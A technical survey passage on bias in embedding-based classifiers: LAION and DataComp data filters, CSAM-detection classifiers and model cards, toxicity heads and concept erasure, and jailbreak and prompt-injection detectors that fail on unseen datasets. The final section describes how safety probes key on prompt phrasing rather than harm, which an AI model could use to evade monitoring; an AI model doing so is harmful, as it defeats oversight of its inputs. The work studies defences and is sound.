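Caption filtering also removes far more data. LAION started with about 50 billion pairs and kept roughly one in ten to make LAION-5B. For the English-language part, it required a similarity of at least 0.28. DataComp, an academic benchmark for building image datasets, kept the top 30% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs. DataComp chose cut-offs that improved results on tests such as image classification, none of which measured who was left in the data.

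Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined which data this filter removes from CommonPool. They used software to infer the gender, age, religion, sexuality and region that each image-caption pair related to, based on the caption, the image and the website, and compared how often pairs from each group were kept. The filter excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and it kept data relating to Western countries more often than data relating to other regions. It was especially likely to keep data from stock-photo sites and American and British news sites.

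Some of the groups with high exclusion rates were already rare in the raw data, and filtering made them even rarer. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification. For example, if a group accounts for 2% of the pairs, and the filter keeps 20% of its pairs but 30% of everyone else's, the group's share falls to 1.3%.

Software that predicts a person's age or sexuality will often be wrong about individuals, so these results are more reliable as evidence about patterns in words and images than about people. Hong and colleagues tested CommonPool, not LAION's datasets, but they think the findings may carry over because the filtering method is similar.

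The two filters put different groups at risk. LAION's detector disadvantages women and people aged 15 to 29 the most, while caption filtering disadvantages older women and younger men. A developer who measured only the combined effect might see some of the differences cancel out and wrongly conclude that neither filter was biased. An audit should therefore measure each filter separately.

DataComp's filters also left a lot of explicit material in place. Before the caption step, the developers removed images and texts that several toxicity classifiers flagged, but Hong and colleagues still found large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites after both steps. A filter that wrongly flags harmless pictures of women can still miss the explicit material it was built to catch.

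Researchers have trained new versions of CLIP on data selected with the original CLIP, and other developers have used the same datasets to train image generators. A later encoder can therefore inherit a bias from the original even if its developers never use the original's weights. OpenAI had ruled out any deployed use of CLIP in the model's documentation, which Hong and colleagues quote.

### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

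In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated whether LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody could look through five billion images, and viewing or keeping CSAM is a crime in most countries, so Thiel used LAION's own detector scores to narrow the search to links likely to be explicit. Specialised services then compared the images with hashes, the digital fingerprints of material that investigators had already verified.

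Thiel reported 3,226 suspected entries in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because hashes identify only known images, many links no longer worked, and a search that starts from high scores tends to miss abuse images that the detector scored low.

A detector with many false positives can still be useful for this kind of work, because a more reliable check follows and a wrong flag adds only one extra comparison. When a developer uses the same score to select training data, no second check follows, so a harmless picture that is wrongly flagged is left out of the dataset.

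LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. It also published a stricter edition without most of the other explicit material. The revision could not affect models already trained on the original, and matching against lists does not find material that is not on them.

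Some developers would go further and remove every picture of a child from the training data, so that an image generator cannot combine what it learns about children with what it learns about nudity. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this and found that current detection methods cannot identify every picture of a child in a dataset.

### OpenAI's model card for its abuse-image classifier

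LAION published its detector's weights, its training embeddings and a test set, so outsiders could audit it. Companies that sell classifiers for abuse images cannot publish their test data, and until recently they published almost no results either. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) count fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect abuse images not yet in any hash database. They write that customers usually can't find out how such a product works or how often it fails.

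OpenAI (2026) broke with this practice on 16 November 2026, when it released a classifier for abuse images with a model card, which describes a model's purpose, data, performance and weaknesses. The classifier is relevant here for what OpenAI disclosed, not as an example of a head on a frozen encoder. The card has separate sections on offline tests, results by demographic group, tests on real traffic and trials by partner companies. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that collects reports of such material.

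Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 39% of the images tagged as showing Black children and 10% to 16% of the others. If the test set resembles real material, the signal is two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of children in the other groups.

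Leu and colleagues could not measure this kind of error. They found fewer false positives for darker-skinned people, and the OpenAI figures show more misses for Black children. A classifier that gives one group lower scores would produce both results. But the classifiers, images and categories all differ, so the match is only suggestive. Rodriguez and colleagues note that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and they expect OpenAI to look for the cause of the gap.

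According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and has not been tested on video. ROOST makes free software for online safety teams and worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into one of its products. Its president, Camille François, also co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues. Both sources' praise for the card is therefore not entirely independent, although the gaps they describe are unflattering to OpenAI.

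The test on real traffic compared the classifier with OpenAI's existing tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It adds that a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. The second claim follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags means 1.9 times the precision. Both figures are relative to the old tool, so they do not show how many abusive images either tool misses.

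Three partner companies reported results of their own, which Newsroom America lists together although they measure different things.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | precision at a strict threshold |
| invideo AI | one in four flagged cases led to a ban | how often the company took action |
| SafetyKit | the classifier found 90% of cases with sexualized drawings or animations of children | true-positive rate for one type of image |

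A platform cannot assume it would get the same 72%, because abuse images may be rarer among its uploads. ROOST says the card includes a warning that test-set results can differ greatly from results on live traffic.

### What outsiders can check when the test data are illegal

Hive, a company that sells content moderation, offers a classifier that works on embeddings. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documentation describes three steps. The system computes embeddings of the image or video, permanently deletes the original, and then classifies the embeddings. Hive developed the product with Thorn, a nonprofit that makes software against child abuse, and presents the deletion as a way to avoid storing illegal material. (It is now merging this service with one that matches hashes.)

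The design solves a legal problem but makes auditing harder. Once Hive has deleted the picture, its staff cannot look at it again to check whether a high score was right. Only a customer who still has the upload can do that. The documentation states that the class scores add up to 1, but it gives no error rates and does not specify which encoder produces the embeddings or whether its weights are frozen.

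Outsiders with access to such a service can still measure false positives. They can submit harmless pictures of children and adults, as Leu and colleagues did with nudity detectors, and compare the rates by age, gender and skin tone. They cannot lawfully measure the share of abuse images that the classifier misses, which is the most important error for this task.

How a developer built the classifier affects how much of it outsiders can test. According to François and colleagues, some companies train on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age and flag pictures that score high for nudity and low for age. Researchers can test the nudity detector and the age model on legal images, for example by checking whether the age estimates are worse for some groups. But the combination misses abuse images in which the child's face is hidden or there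 is no obvious nudity, and testing each part separately would not show how often that happens. Customers often don't know which approach a vendor has taken.

François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep a verified set of abuse images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive error rates by type of image and demographic group, without access to the data. François and colleagues, like Rando and colleagues, argue against relying on secrecy. They add that safety teams need to know a classifier's weaknesses to decide where to add human review. The case for publishing these weaknesses is stronger for broad figures, such as a miss rate for one age group, than for detailed descriptions of the images the classifier misses.

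In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of these tools. OpenAI trained its classifier on NCMEC's material, so tests on a server run by NCMEC might favour it over one that a British company trained on the UK's police database. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on that database to perform differently. The fairest comparison would use images from a source that none of the developers had trained on.

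## Toxicity classifiers on text embeddings: is the bias in the encoder or the head?

Retraining the head of LAION's nudity detector on balanced data would show how much of its bias comes from CLIP. Researchers have run that experiment on text classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. These classifiers often give a harmless comment a high score because it mentions a group that other commenters insult. An operator can replace a biased head in minutes, but the encoder usually belongs to another company.

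### What Civil Comments contains

Most of the experiments use Civil Comments, a public collection of 1.8 million comments on online articles. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset with labels from crowd workers, who rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation.

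For 450,000 of the comments, the workers also recorded which genders, sexual orientations, religions, ethnicities and disabilities the text refers to. They judged meaning rather than keywords, so "same-sex marriage" counts as a reference to gay people. The labels contain no information about the commenters.

Overall, 8.0% of the comments are toxic. The share is 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay people.

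These differences are enough to make a mention of a group look like evidence of toxicity. Suppose a logistic regression's only input is whether a comment mentions gay people. The odds of toxicity are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 for comments that do and 0.08/0.92 = 0.087 for the dataset as a whole, so training would give the mention a weight of about ln(0.39/0.087) = 1.5. A full embedding contains better evidence, such as insults, which reduces this weight, but the weight disappears only if the other evidence explains the entire difference between the groups. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) describes the likely result, a classifier that flags comments about some groups more often than other comments, even when the true toxicity is the same.

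*UNMASK* (2026) looked for such shortcuts in Civil Comments classifiers built on the encoders BERT and RoBERTa. The encoders were probably fine-tuned (trained further on the task), as is usual for both. The paper identified ten misleading features that both classifiers relied on in every training run. Six of the ten contain identity terms, such as religious keywords and the names of ethnic groups.

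### Measures that expose the bias

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier treats a group that few comments mention. Borkan and colleagues therefore define three versions of AUROC per group, each comparing a different combination of harmless and toxic comments.

- Subgroup AUROC compares harmless and toxic comments that all mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot recognise abuse among comments about this group.
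- BPSN AUROC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUROC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value points to missed abuse.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group of comments that share a label and mention the same identity, and it depends on the classifier's threshold. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that includes the most widely used version of Civil Comments, computes it for eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each identity has one group of harmless comments and one of toxic comments, which makes 16 overlapping groups. The training and test comments come from different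 articles.

The following invented example has 1,000 comments, of which 50 mention a certain group. The classifier flags scores above 0.5.

| Comments | Number | Scores | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention, harmless | 900 | all 0.1 | 900 |
| No mention, toxic | 50 | all 0.7 | 50 |
| Mention, harmless | 40 | 10 at 0.3, 30 at 0.8 | 10 |
| Mention, toxic | 10 | all 0.9 | 10 |

The classifier labels 970 of the 1,000 comments correctly, so its accuracy is 97%, and its overall AUROC is also 0.97. Yet it flags 30 of the 40 harmless comments that mention the group, so its worst-group accuracy is 25%. The subgroup AUROC is 1 because every toxic comment about the group scores higher than every harmless one. Of the three AUROCs, only the BPSN AUROC, at 0.25, reflects the problem. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would stop the classifier from flagging any harmless comments, but it would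 then miss all 50 toxic comments that do not mention the group.

Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in an early version of Perspective, a toxicity scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. (Perspective is not a head on a frozen encoder.) They tested it on simple artificial sentences that were clearly toxic or clearly harmless. For the term "homosexual", the subgroup AUROC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing. Jigsaw then added harmless training comments that used such words, and in a later version the BPSN AUROC was 0.91.

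The bias had shrunk but not disappeared. By another measure in the paper, the later version still gave a harmless sentence with "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence without it about 95% of the time. On real comments, the improvement was clear for short texts but slight overall, and groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples, such as Black and Asian people, did not benefit. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) later found that the bias in Perspective reappeared when the test sentences followed different templates.

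### Retraining only the head

Perspective's improvement shows that training data matter, but not whether the bias is in the encoder or the head. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned BERT with a linear head on Civil Comments in the ordinary way. They then kept the encoder fixed and replaced the head with a logistic regression trained on the embeddings of held-out comments, selected so that all groups were equally represented. To use more of the data, they repeated this with ten random balanced selections and averaged the weights.

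| Method | What it trains with group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| New head on balanced data | the head | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | the whole network | 69.9% | 88.9% |

The new head raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, so a large part of the bias came from how the old head weighted the embedding. Mean accuracy fell by 4.9 points. On a million comments with the same mix as the training data, that would mean 49,000 more errors.

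After the change, the classifier still misclassified about 30% of the comments in its worst group. Group DRO, an earlier method that trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest error, did no better there. This kind of encoder training therefore does not easily remove the remaining errors, which may come from unreliable labels or comments that are hard to judge.

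Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the weights given to the features rather than in the features. However, their evidence on text comes from an encoder that had already been fine-tuned to recognise toxicity. A general-purpose encoder may represent toxicity less clearly, which would make it harder for a new head to detect. But it also hasn't learned the association between groups and toxicity from these labels, which might make the new head's task easier. The 14.5-point improvement therefore doesn't show how much an operator would gain with a frozen general-purpose encoder.

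*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method helps. It investigates reports that a new head improves worst-group accuracy even when its training data are as unbalanced as the original data. The experiments varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, both in the data for the whole network and in the data for the new head. A new head brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the data for the whole network, and it made the classifier worse when they were less balanced.

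On Civil Comments, again with a fine-tuned BERT, retraining the head at a given balance produced nearly the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that balance. So the benefit comes from the data, and retraining only the head takes the least computation. In training of normal length, Hill and colleagues found no strong sign of the geometric cause they first suspected, which was that fine-tuning pulls the embeddings of each class towards an average dominated by the larger groups.

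### What a new head cannot repair

Suppose an encoder records abusiveness in one coordinate and the mention of a group in another. A harmless comment about the group has the embedding (0, 1), and an insult that does not mention it has (1, 0). A head with the weights (1, 1) gives both a score of 1. Retraining the head on balanced data can change the weights to (1, 0), which removes the bias. Now suppose the encoder records only the sum of the two. Both comments then have the embedding 1, so no head can separate them.

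Conditional entanglement also limits how much a new head can help. If abuse of one religion shifts the embedding in one direction and abuse of another shifts it in the opposite direction, a new logistic regression fails, but a small multilayer network may succeed with enough training examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately created such limits using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and an object in the bottom half. The task was to classify the object, but during training the digit nearly always matched the correct answer. A new head could usually recover the object from the embedding, even when the original classifier relied only on the digit. The exception was when the digit always predicted the answer and the object was hard to recognise (a car or a truck), so training did little to make the encoder represent the object.

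Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is closer to what an operator with a frozen encoder faces. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape, which researchers measure using pictures where the two conflict. A standard network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only its head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on those images reached 81.4%. Most of the possible change therefore required training the encoder too. The new head also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

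In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reached a similar conclusion with medical data. A new head could raise accuracy for the worst-performing group, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading features.

An auditor can test whether the bias is in the encoder or the head by retraining the head on balanced data. If a group's false-positive rate falls to that of other groups, the bias was in the old head. If it does not, the encoder is the most likely source, but the auditor should try a nonlinear head and check the labels before concluding this. The rate would also stay high if crowd workers had rated harmless comments about the group as toxic.

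### Erasing a group from the embedding

Developers can also edit the embeddings before passing them to any head. Linear concept erasure changes embeddings so that no linear classifier can tell, for example, whether a comment mentions a certain group. It requires group labels but no toxicity labels, and every head trained afterwards uses the edited embeddings.

The simplest version removes one direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from the average embedding of comments without the mention to the average of those with it, and let μ be the average of all embeddings. The edited embedding is

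r(z) = z − (u·(z − μ)) u

For example, if the two averages are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4) and both kinds of comment are equally common, then u = (1, 0) and μ = (0.5, 0.4). A comment at (0.8, 0.9) moves to (0.5, 0.9). Every other comment's first coordinate also becomes 0.5, so both averages become (0.5, 0.4).

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal averages are exactly what is needed. If the average embedding is the same with and without the mention, no linear classifier can predict the mention better than a constant guess, and if the averages differ, some linear classifier can. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the embeddings:

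r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − μ)

The matrix W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part of the rescaled embedding that varies with the group label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from z removes the group information and keeps as much of the rest as possible.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on a frozen BERT, with a logistic regression that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They measured bias as the typical difference between women's and men's true-positive rates for a profession.

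| Embeddings and head | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, head refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by two points and removed more than half of the gap, but refitting the head on the edited embeddings brought most of the gap back. Erasure guarantees that the averages for women and men are equal over all professions together, but they can still differ within a profession. A refitted head can pick up those differences, which helps explain why the gap returned.

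For toxicity, equal averages can be harmful. About 28% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, against 8% overall. Suppose a linear head scores toxic comments 1 point higher than harmless ones, whether or not they mention gay people. This head is fair, but its average score is 0.2 points higher for comments that mention gay people, because more of them are toxic. Erasure makes the two averages equal by lowering the scores of all comments that mention gay people by 0.2 points, including the abusive ones. The classifier would then flag fewer harmless comments about gay people but miss more of the attacks on them. A developer can avoid this by fitting the erasure on data in which comments that mention gay people are toxic as often as those that don't.

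The loss of accuracy also grows with the correlation between the group and the label. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) erased the language of a text (English, German or French) from the embeddings of a toxicity classifier with a fine-tuned encoder. They varied how strongly toxicity correlated with English in the training data. Existing methods removed more useful information as the correlation increased. Their own method, SPLICE, also requires the covariance between the embedding and the toxicity label to stay the same, and it kept more accuracy when the correlation was strong.

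Holstege and colleagues also prove that this advantage has a limit. If a developer erases the same directions with two different methods and then refits a logistic regression without regularization (a penalty on large weights), the predictions are identical. SPLICE can make the remaining information easier for a penalized or unchanged head to use, but it cannot restore information that lay only in the erased directions.

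None of these guarantees applies to a head with several layers, such as the one in LionGuard 2. For example, if comments that mention a group are split evenly between −1 and 1 on some coordinate, and all others lie at 0, the averages are equal but a small network can still tell the two sets apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore applies LEACE first and then makes the whole distributions of embeddings similar. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless the developer knows in detail how the data came about.

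### Does a group occupy one direction?

Removing one direction is enough only if the embedding stores the group along that direction. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (ESANN, 2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested this assumption on frozen encoders from eleven model families, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. They used eight datasets with identity-group labels, including Civil Comments. For each pair of encoder and dataset, they trained a linear head and a network with one hidden layer to detect the groups. If the network did much better, the embedding would hold information about the groups that no single direction captures.

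Across all the results, the linear head was better by a negligible 0.08 standard deviations, but on Civil Comments the network was better by a moderate 0.47. When Schröder and colleagues trained both heads on Civil Comments and tested them on other datasets, the network was still better, so it had not merely memorised quirks of the labels. Civil Comments has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as the two other hate-speech datasets, which may be why the larger head does better there.

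The scores differ much more between datasets than between heads. Schröder and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Linear heads scored close to 1 for gender in biographies, which they could infer from pronouns. On Civil Comments, they scored between 0.16 with DeBERTa and 0.60 with OpenAI's encoders. The test of LEACE on biographies therefore used one of the easiest attributes to detect, and its results may not carry over to religion or ethnicity in online comments. Inconsistent labels could also explain part of the difference between datasets.

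Erasure may still fail even if a linear head performs as well as a network. The embedding may store an attribute in several ways, so a network can recover it after the main direction is removed. To rule this out, a developer has to train a new nonlinear head on the edited embeddings and check that it does no better than chance at predicting the attribute. Schröder and colleagues compared the heads only on unedited embeddings.

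### Dialect and quoted abuse

Dialect is harder to audit than the mention of a group because it shows in the style of a text, often without any single word that marks it. One of the datasets that Schröder and colleagues used, TwitterAAE, has automatic labels for tweets in African American English. Linear heads on five families of frozen encoders detected the dialect with scores of 0.77 to 0.94, but those on OpenAI's embeddings did no better than guessing.

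This could mean that OpenAI's encoders discard the dialect. If so, a toxicity head could hardly flag one dialect more often than the other, and developers could not use the embeddings to check for dialect bias. A technical failure is also plausible, since training on this dataset did not converge for many of the other encoders. The experiment measured whether a head can detect the dialect, which is information a toxicity head may or may not use. The Singlish benchmark on which LionGuard 2's developers compared their head with Llama Guard 3 did test moderation, but its F1 scores don't separate wrongly flagged Singlish from missed abuse.

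People who quote an insult to condemn it use the same words as people who mean it. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* attributes the misclassification of such quotes to classifiers that cannot use context and so associate a word with its most common use in the training data. Its evidence is about Perspective, so it does not show how well frozen text embeddings distinguish the two uses. The group measures for Civil Comments would not reveal the problem, because the identity labels record only that a comment mentions a group.

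An auditor could test a frozen encoder by training a new head to distinguish insults from comments that quote and reject them. If neither a linear nor a small nonlinear head can do this on new examples, the encoder is probably the problem. If a new head succeeds where the deployed one fails, the embedding contains the distinction, and the developer can correct the errors with better training data.

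## Malicious-prompt detectors: scores on datasets they were not trained on

Operators of AI assistants use detectors to screen incoming text for jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful material, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in something the assistant will read, such as an email. Developers usually train these detectors on a few public datasets and test them on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The scores are often close to perfect, but they can be much lower on a dataset the detector was not trained on.

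### NVIDIA's jailbreak detector

NVIDIA's NemoGuard JailbreakDetect checks a user's prompt before the language model receives it. Its design comes from *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024), which compared four encoders and several kinds of head. The best combination was a random forest head on a frozen encoder from Snowflake, which turns a text of up to 8,192 tokens into 768 numbers.

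A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one coordinate of the embedding, such as whether coordinate 12 is above 0.3. This one has 100 trees, each up to 20 tests deep. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect* repository on Hugging Face, which holds the head but not the encoder, is 4.8 megabytes.

Galinkin and Sablotny collected 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and trained the head on 80% of all the prompts. They then compared the head with Prompt Guard, a fine-tuned detector from Meta, on three sets of prompts.

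| Test data | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Prompt Guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining 20% of their own data | 0.833 | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.452 |
| JailbreakHub | 0.960 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.303 |
| ToxicChat | 0.283 | 81.3% | 0.2% | 0.529 |

NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* page gives scores only for JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and similar places. Detectors normally do worse on new data than on held-back prompts from their own sources. This one did much better on JailbreakHub, which suggests that its training data included the same or similar prompts.

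NVIDIA may have trained its detector on the prompts it later used to test it. The published error rates fit a test set of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts, where 29 missed jailbreaks and 24 false positives would give exactly the reported F1. NVIDIA's page lists a dataset with the same two counts, under the name WildJailbreak, among the training data. The other explanation is that NVIDIA attached the test set's size to the wrong name.

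The paper lists different training data, but Galinkin and Sablotny credit both JailbreakHub and their largest training source to Shen and colleagues (2024) and describe no check for overlap between them. However, a random forest trained on the same prompts with a different encoder flagged 14.3% of JailbreakHub's harmless prompts, compared with 0.9% of those in the 20% test set. It would be unlikely to flag so many if it had been trained on them, so any overlap may be limited to the jailbreaks.

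ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, is better evidence about new data. The detector missed about four in five of the jailbreaks in it. Galinkin and Sablotny think a few of ToxicChat's labels are wrong, but Prompt Guard missed only 19% with the same labels. The forest with the other encoder missed 30% and flagged 4.6% of the harmless prompts. Some of the detector's misses may therefore come from a threshold that was too strict for this dataset.

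NVIDIA no longer supports the packaged version of *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* (2025), according to its catalogue entry, last updated in August 2025. The classifier remains available, and the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit still includes code that loads it.

### What a probe learns from two datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated why such detectors fail on new data. They trained probes on the activations of seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe was a support vector machine trained on up to 500 prompts from each of two datasets, one harmless and one malicious. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

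Wang and colleagues then tested probes on three datasets the probes had not been trained on. The probes passed 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. But they caught at most 43% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 31% of those in HarmBench. One probe on Gemma 3 27B, which had scored 99.4% on data like its training data, caught none of the HarmBench prompts.

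The training data is a likely explanation. The malicious prompts in this experiment were mostly questions, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. AdvBench also consists of instructions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would score almost perfectly on the training sources but classify most of AdvBench as harmless.

Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes respond to. They began with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary alone, so a high score on them isn't evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. The comparison doesn't show that the probes use vocabulary, however.

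Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the prompts' form. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes, trained on the original prompts, still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these versions without changing their meaning, most of the false positives disappeared.

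| Language model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and rephrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instruction patterns, meaning the typical phrasing and layout of the malicious prompts. The results for the cleaned prompts are strong evidence that these probes don't need harmful content to flag a prompt. The results for the rephrased prompts are weaker evidence, because the probes tended to classify any unfamiliar text as harmless. Settling the question would also require rephrasing the harmful originals and checking whether the probes still caught them. The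 cleaning could also have left traces of its own, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, even where the result was odd.

Single words can also cause false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Changing the classifier head made little difference. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts correctly. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on unseen data.

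The language models themselves did much better. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they report this test only for the original prompts, which are easy to separate, and not for the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where the probes failed.

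### The leave-one-dataset-out test

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two datasets, so a classifier trained on more varied data might do better. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary emails and instructions.

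Developers commonly use five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the data, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test set. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. A leave-one-dataset-out test divides the data by source instead. For datasets D₁ to Dₖ,

score(i) = M(h₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where h₋ᵢ is a head trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is the chosen measure, such as accuracy. The test requires one head per dataset. With a frozen encoder this is cheap, because the developer computes the embeddings once and each logistic regression trains in minutes.

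Fomin trained logistic-regression probes on four language models and compared the two methods. (The test used 17 datasets because Fomin merged two that shared the same task.)

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
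| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random malicious one rises from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8% on unseen datasets. Cross-validation also understates the differences between the four models, whose scores are within 0.003 of each other in cross-validation but up to 0.09 apart on unseen datasets.

The averages hide much larger differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are instructions hidden in the output of software tools, and 90.8% of AdvBench, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the Dolly instructions and 17.4% of the Enron emails. Results on the same dataset also vary between models. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, and a probe on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B caught 29% or 65%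 of them, depending on the layer.

More training sources seem to help. On the same Llama 3.1 8B model, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on two datasets caught only 15% and 42% of AdvBench prompts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different heads and harmless data.

The pooled AUROC falls when a head ranks prompts badly, but also when it ranks them well and gives them all low scores. Fomin calculated it from the combined scores of all 17 heads because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts and so have no AUROC of their own. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, so shifted scores probably explain part of the gap. Both kinds of error will affect an operator who has to choose one threshold in advance.

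Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model may not catch these errors. Majhi and colleagues found that their word-frequency classifiers confidently classified 72% of the attacks from unseen sources as harmless, so their system never passed those prompts to the larger model in its last stage.

A leave-one-dataset-out score can still be too optimistic, because the remaining datasets may contain similar attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of plain harmful requests. Fomin's probe classified 71.1% of these requests correctly when one dataset was left out at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. The test also provides little evidence of how a detector would perform against attackers who adapt to it, which the later section on production probes at Anthropic and Google covers.

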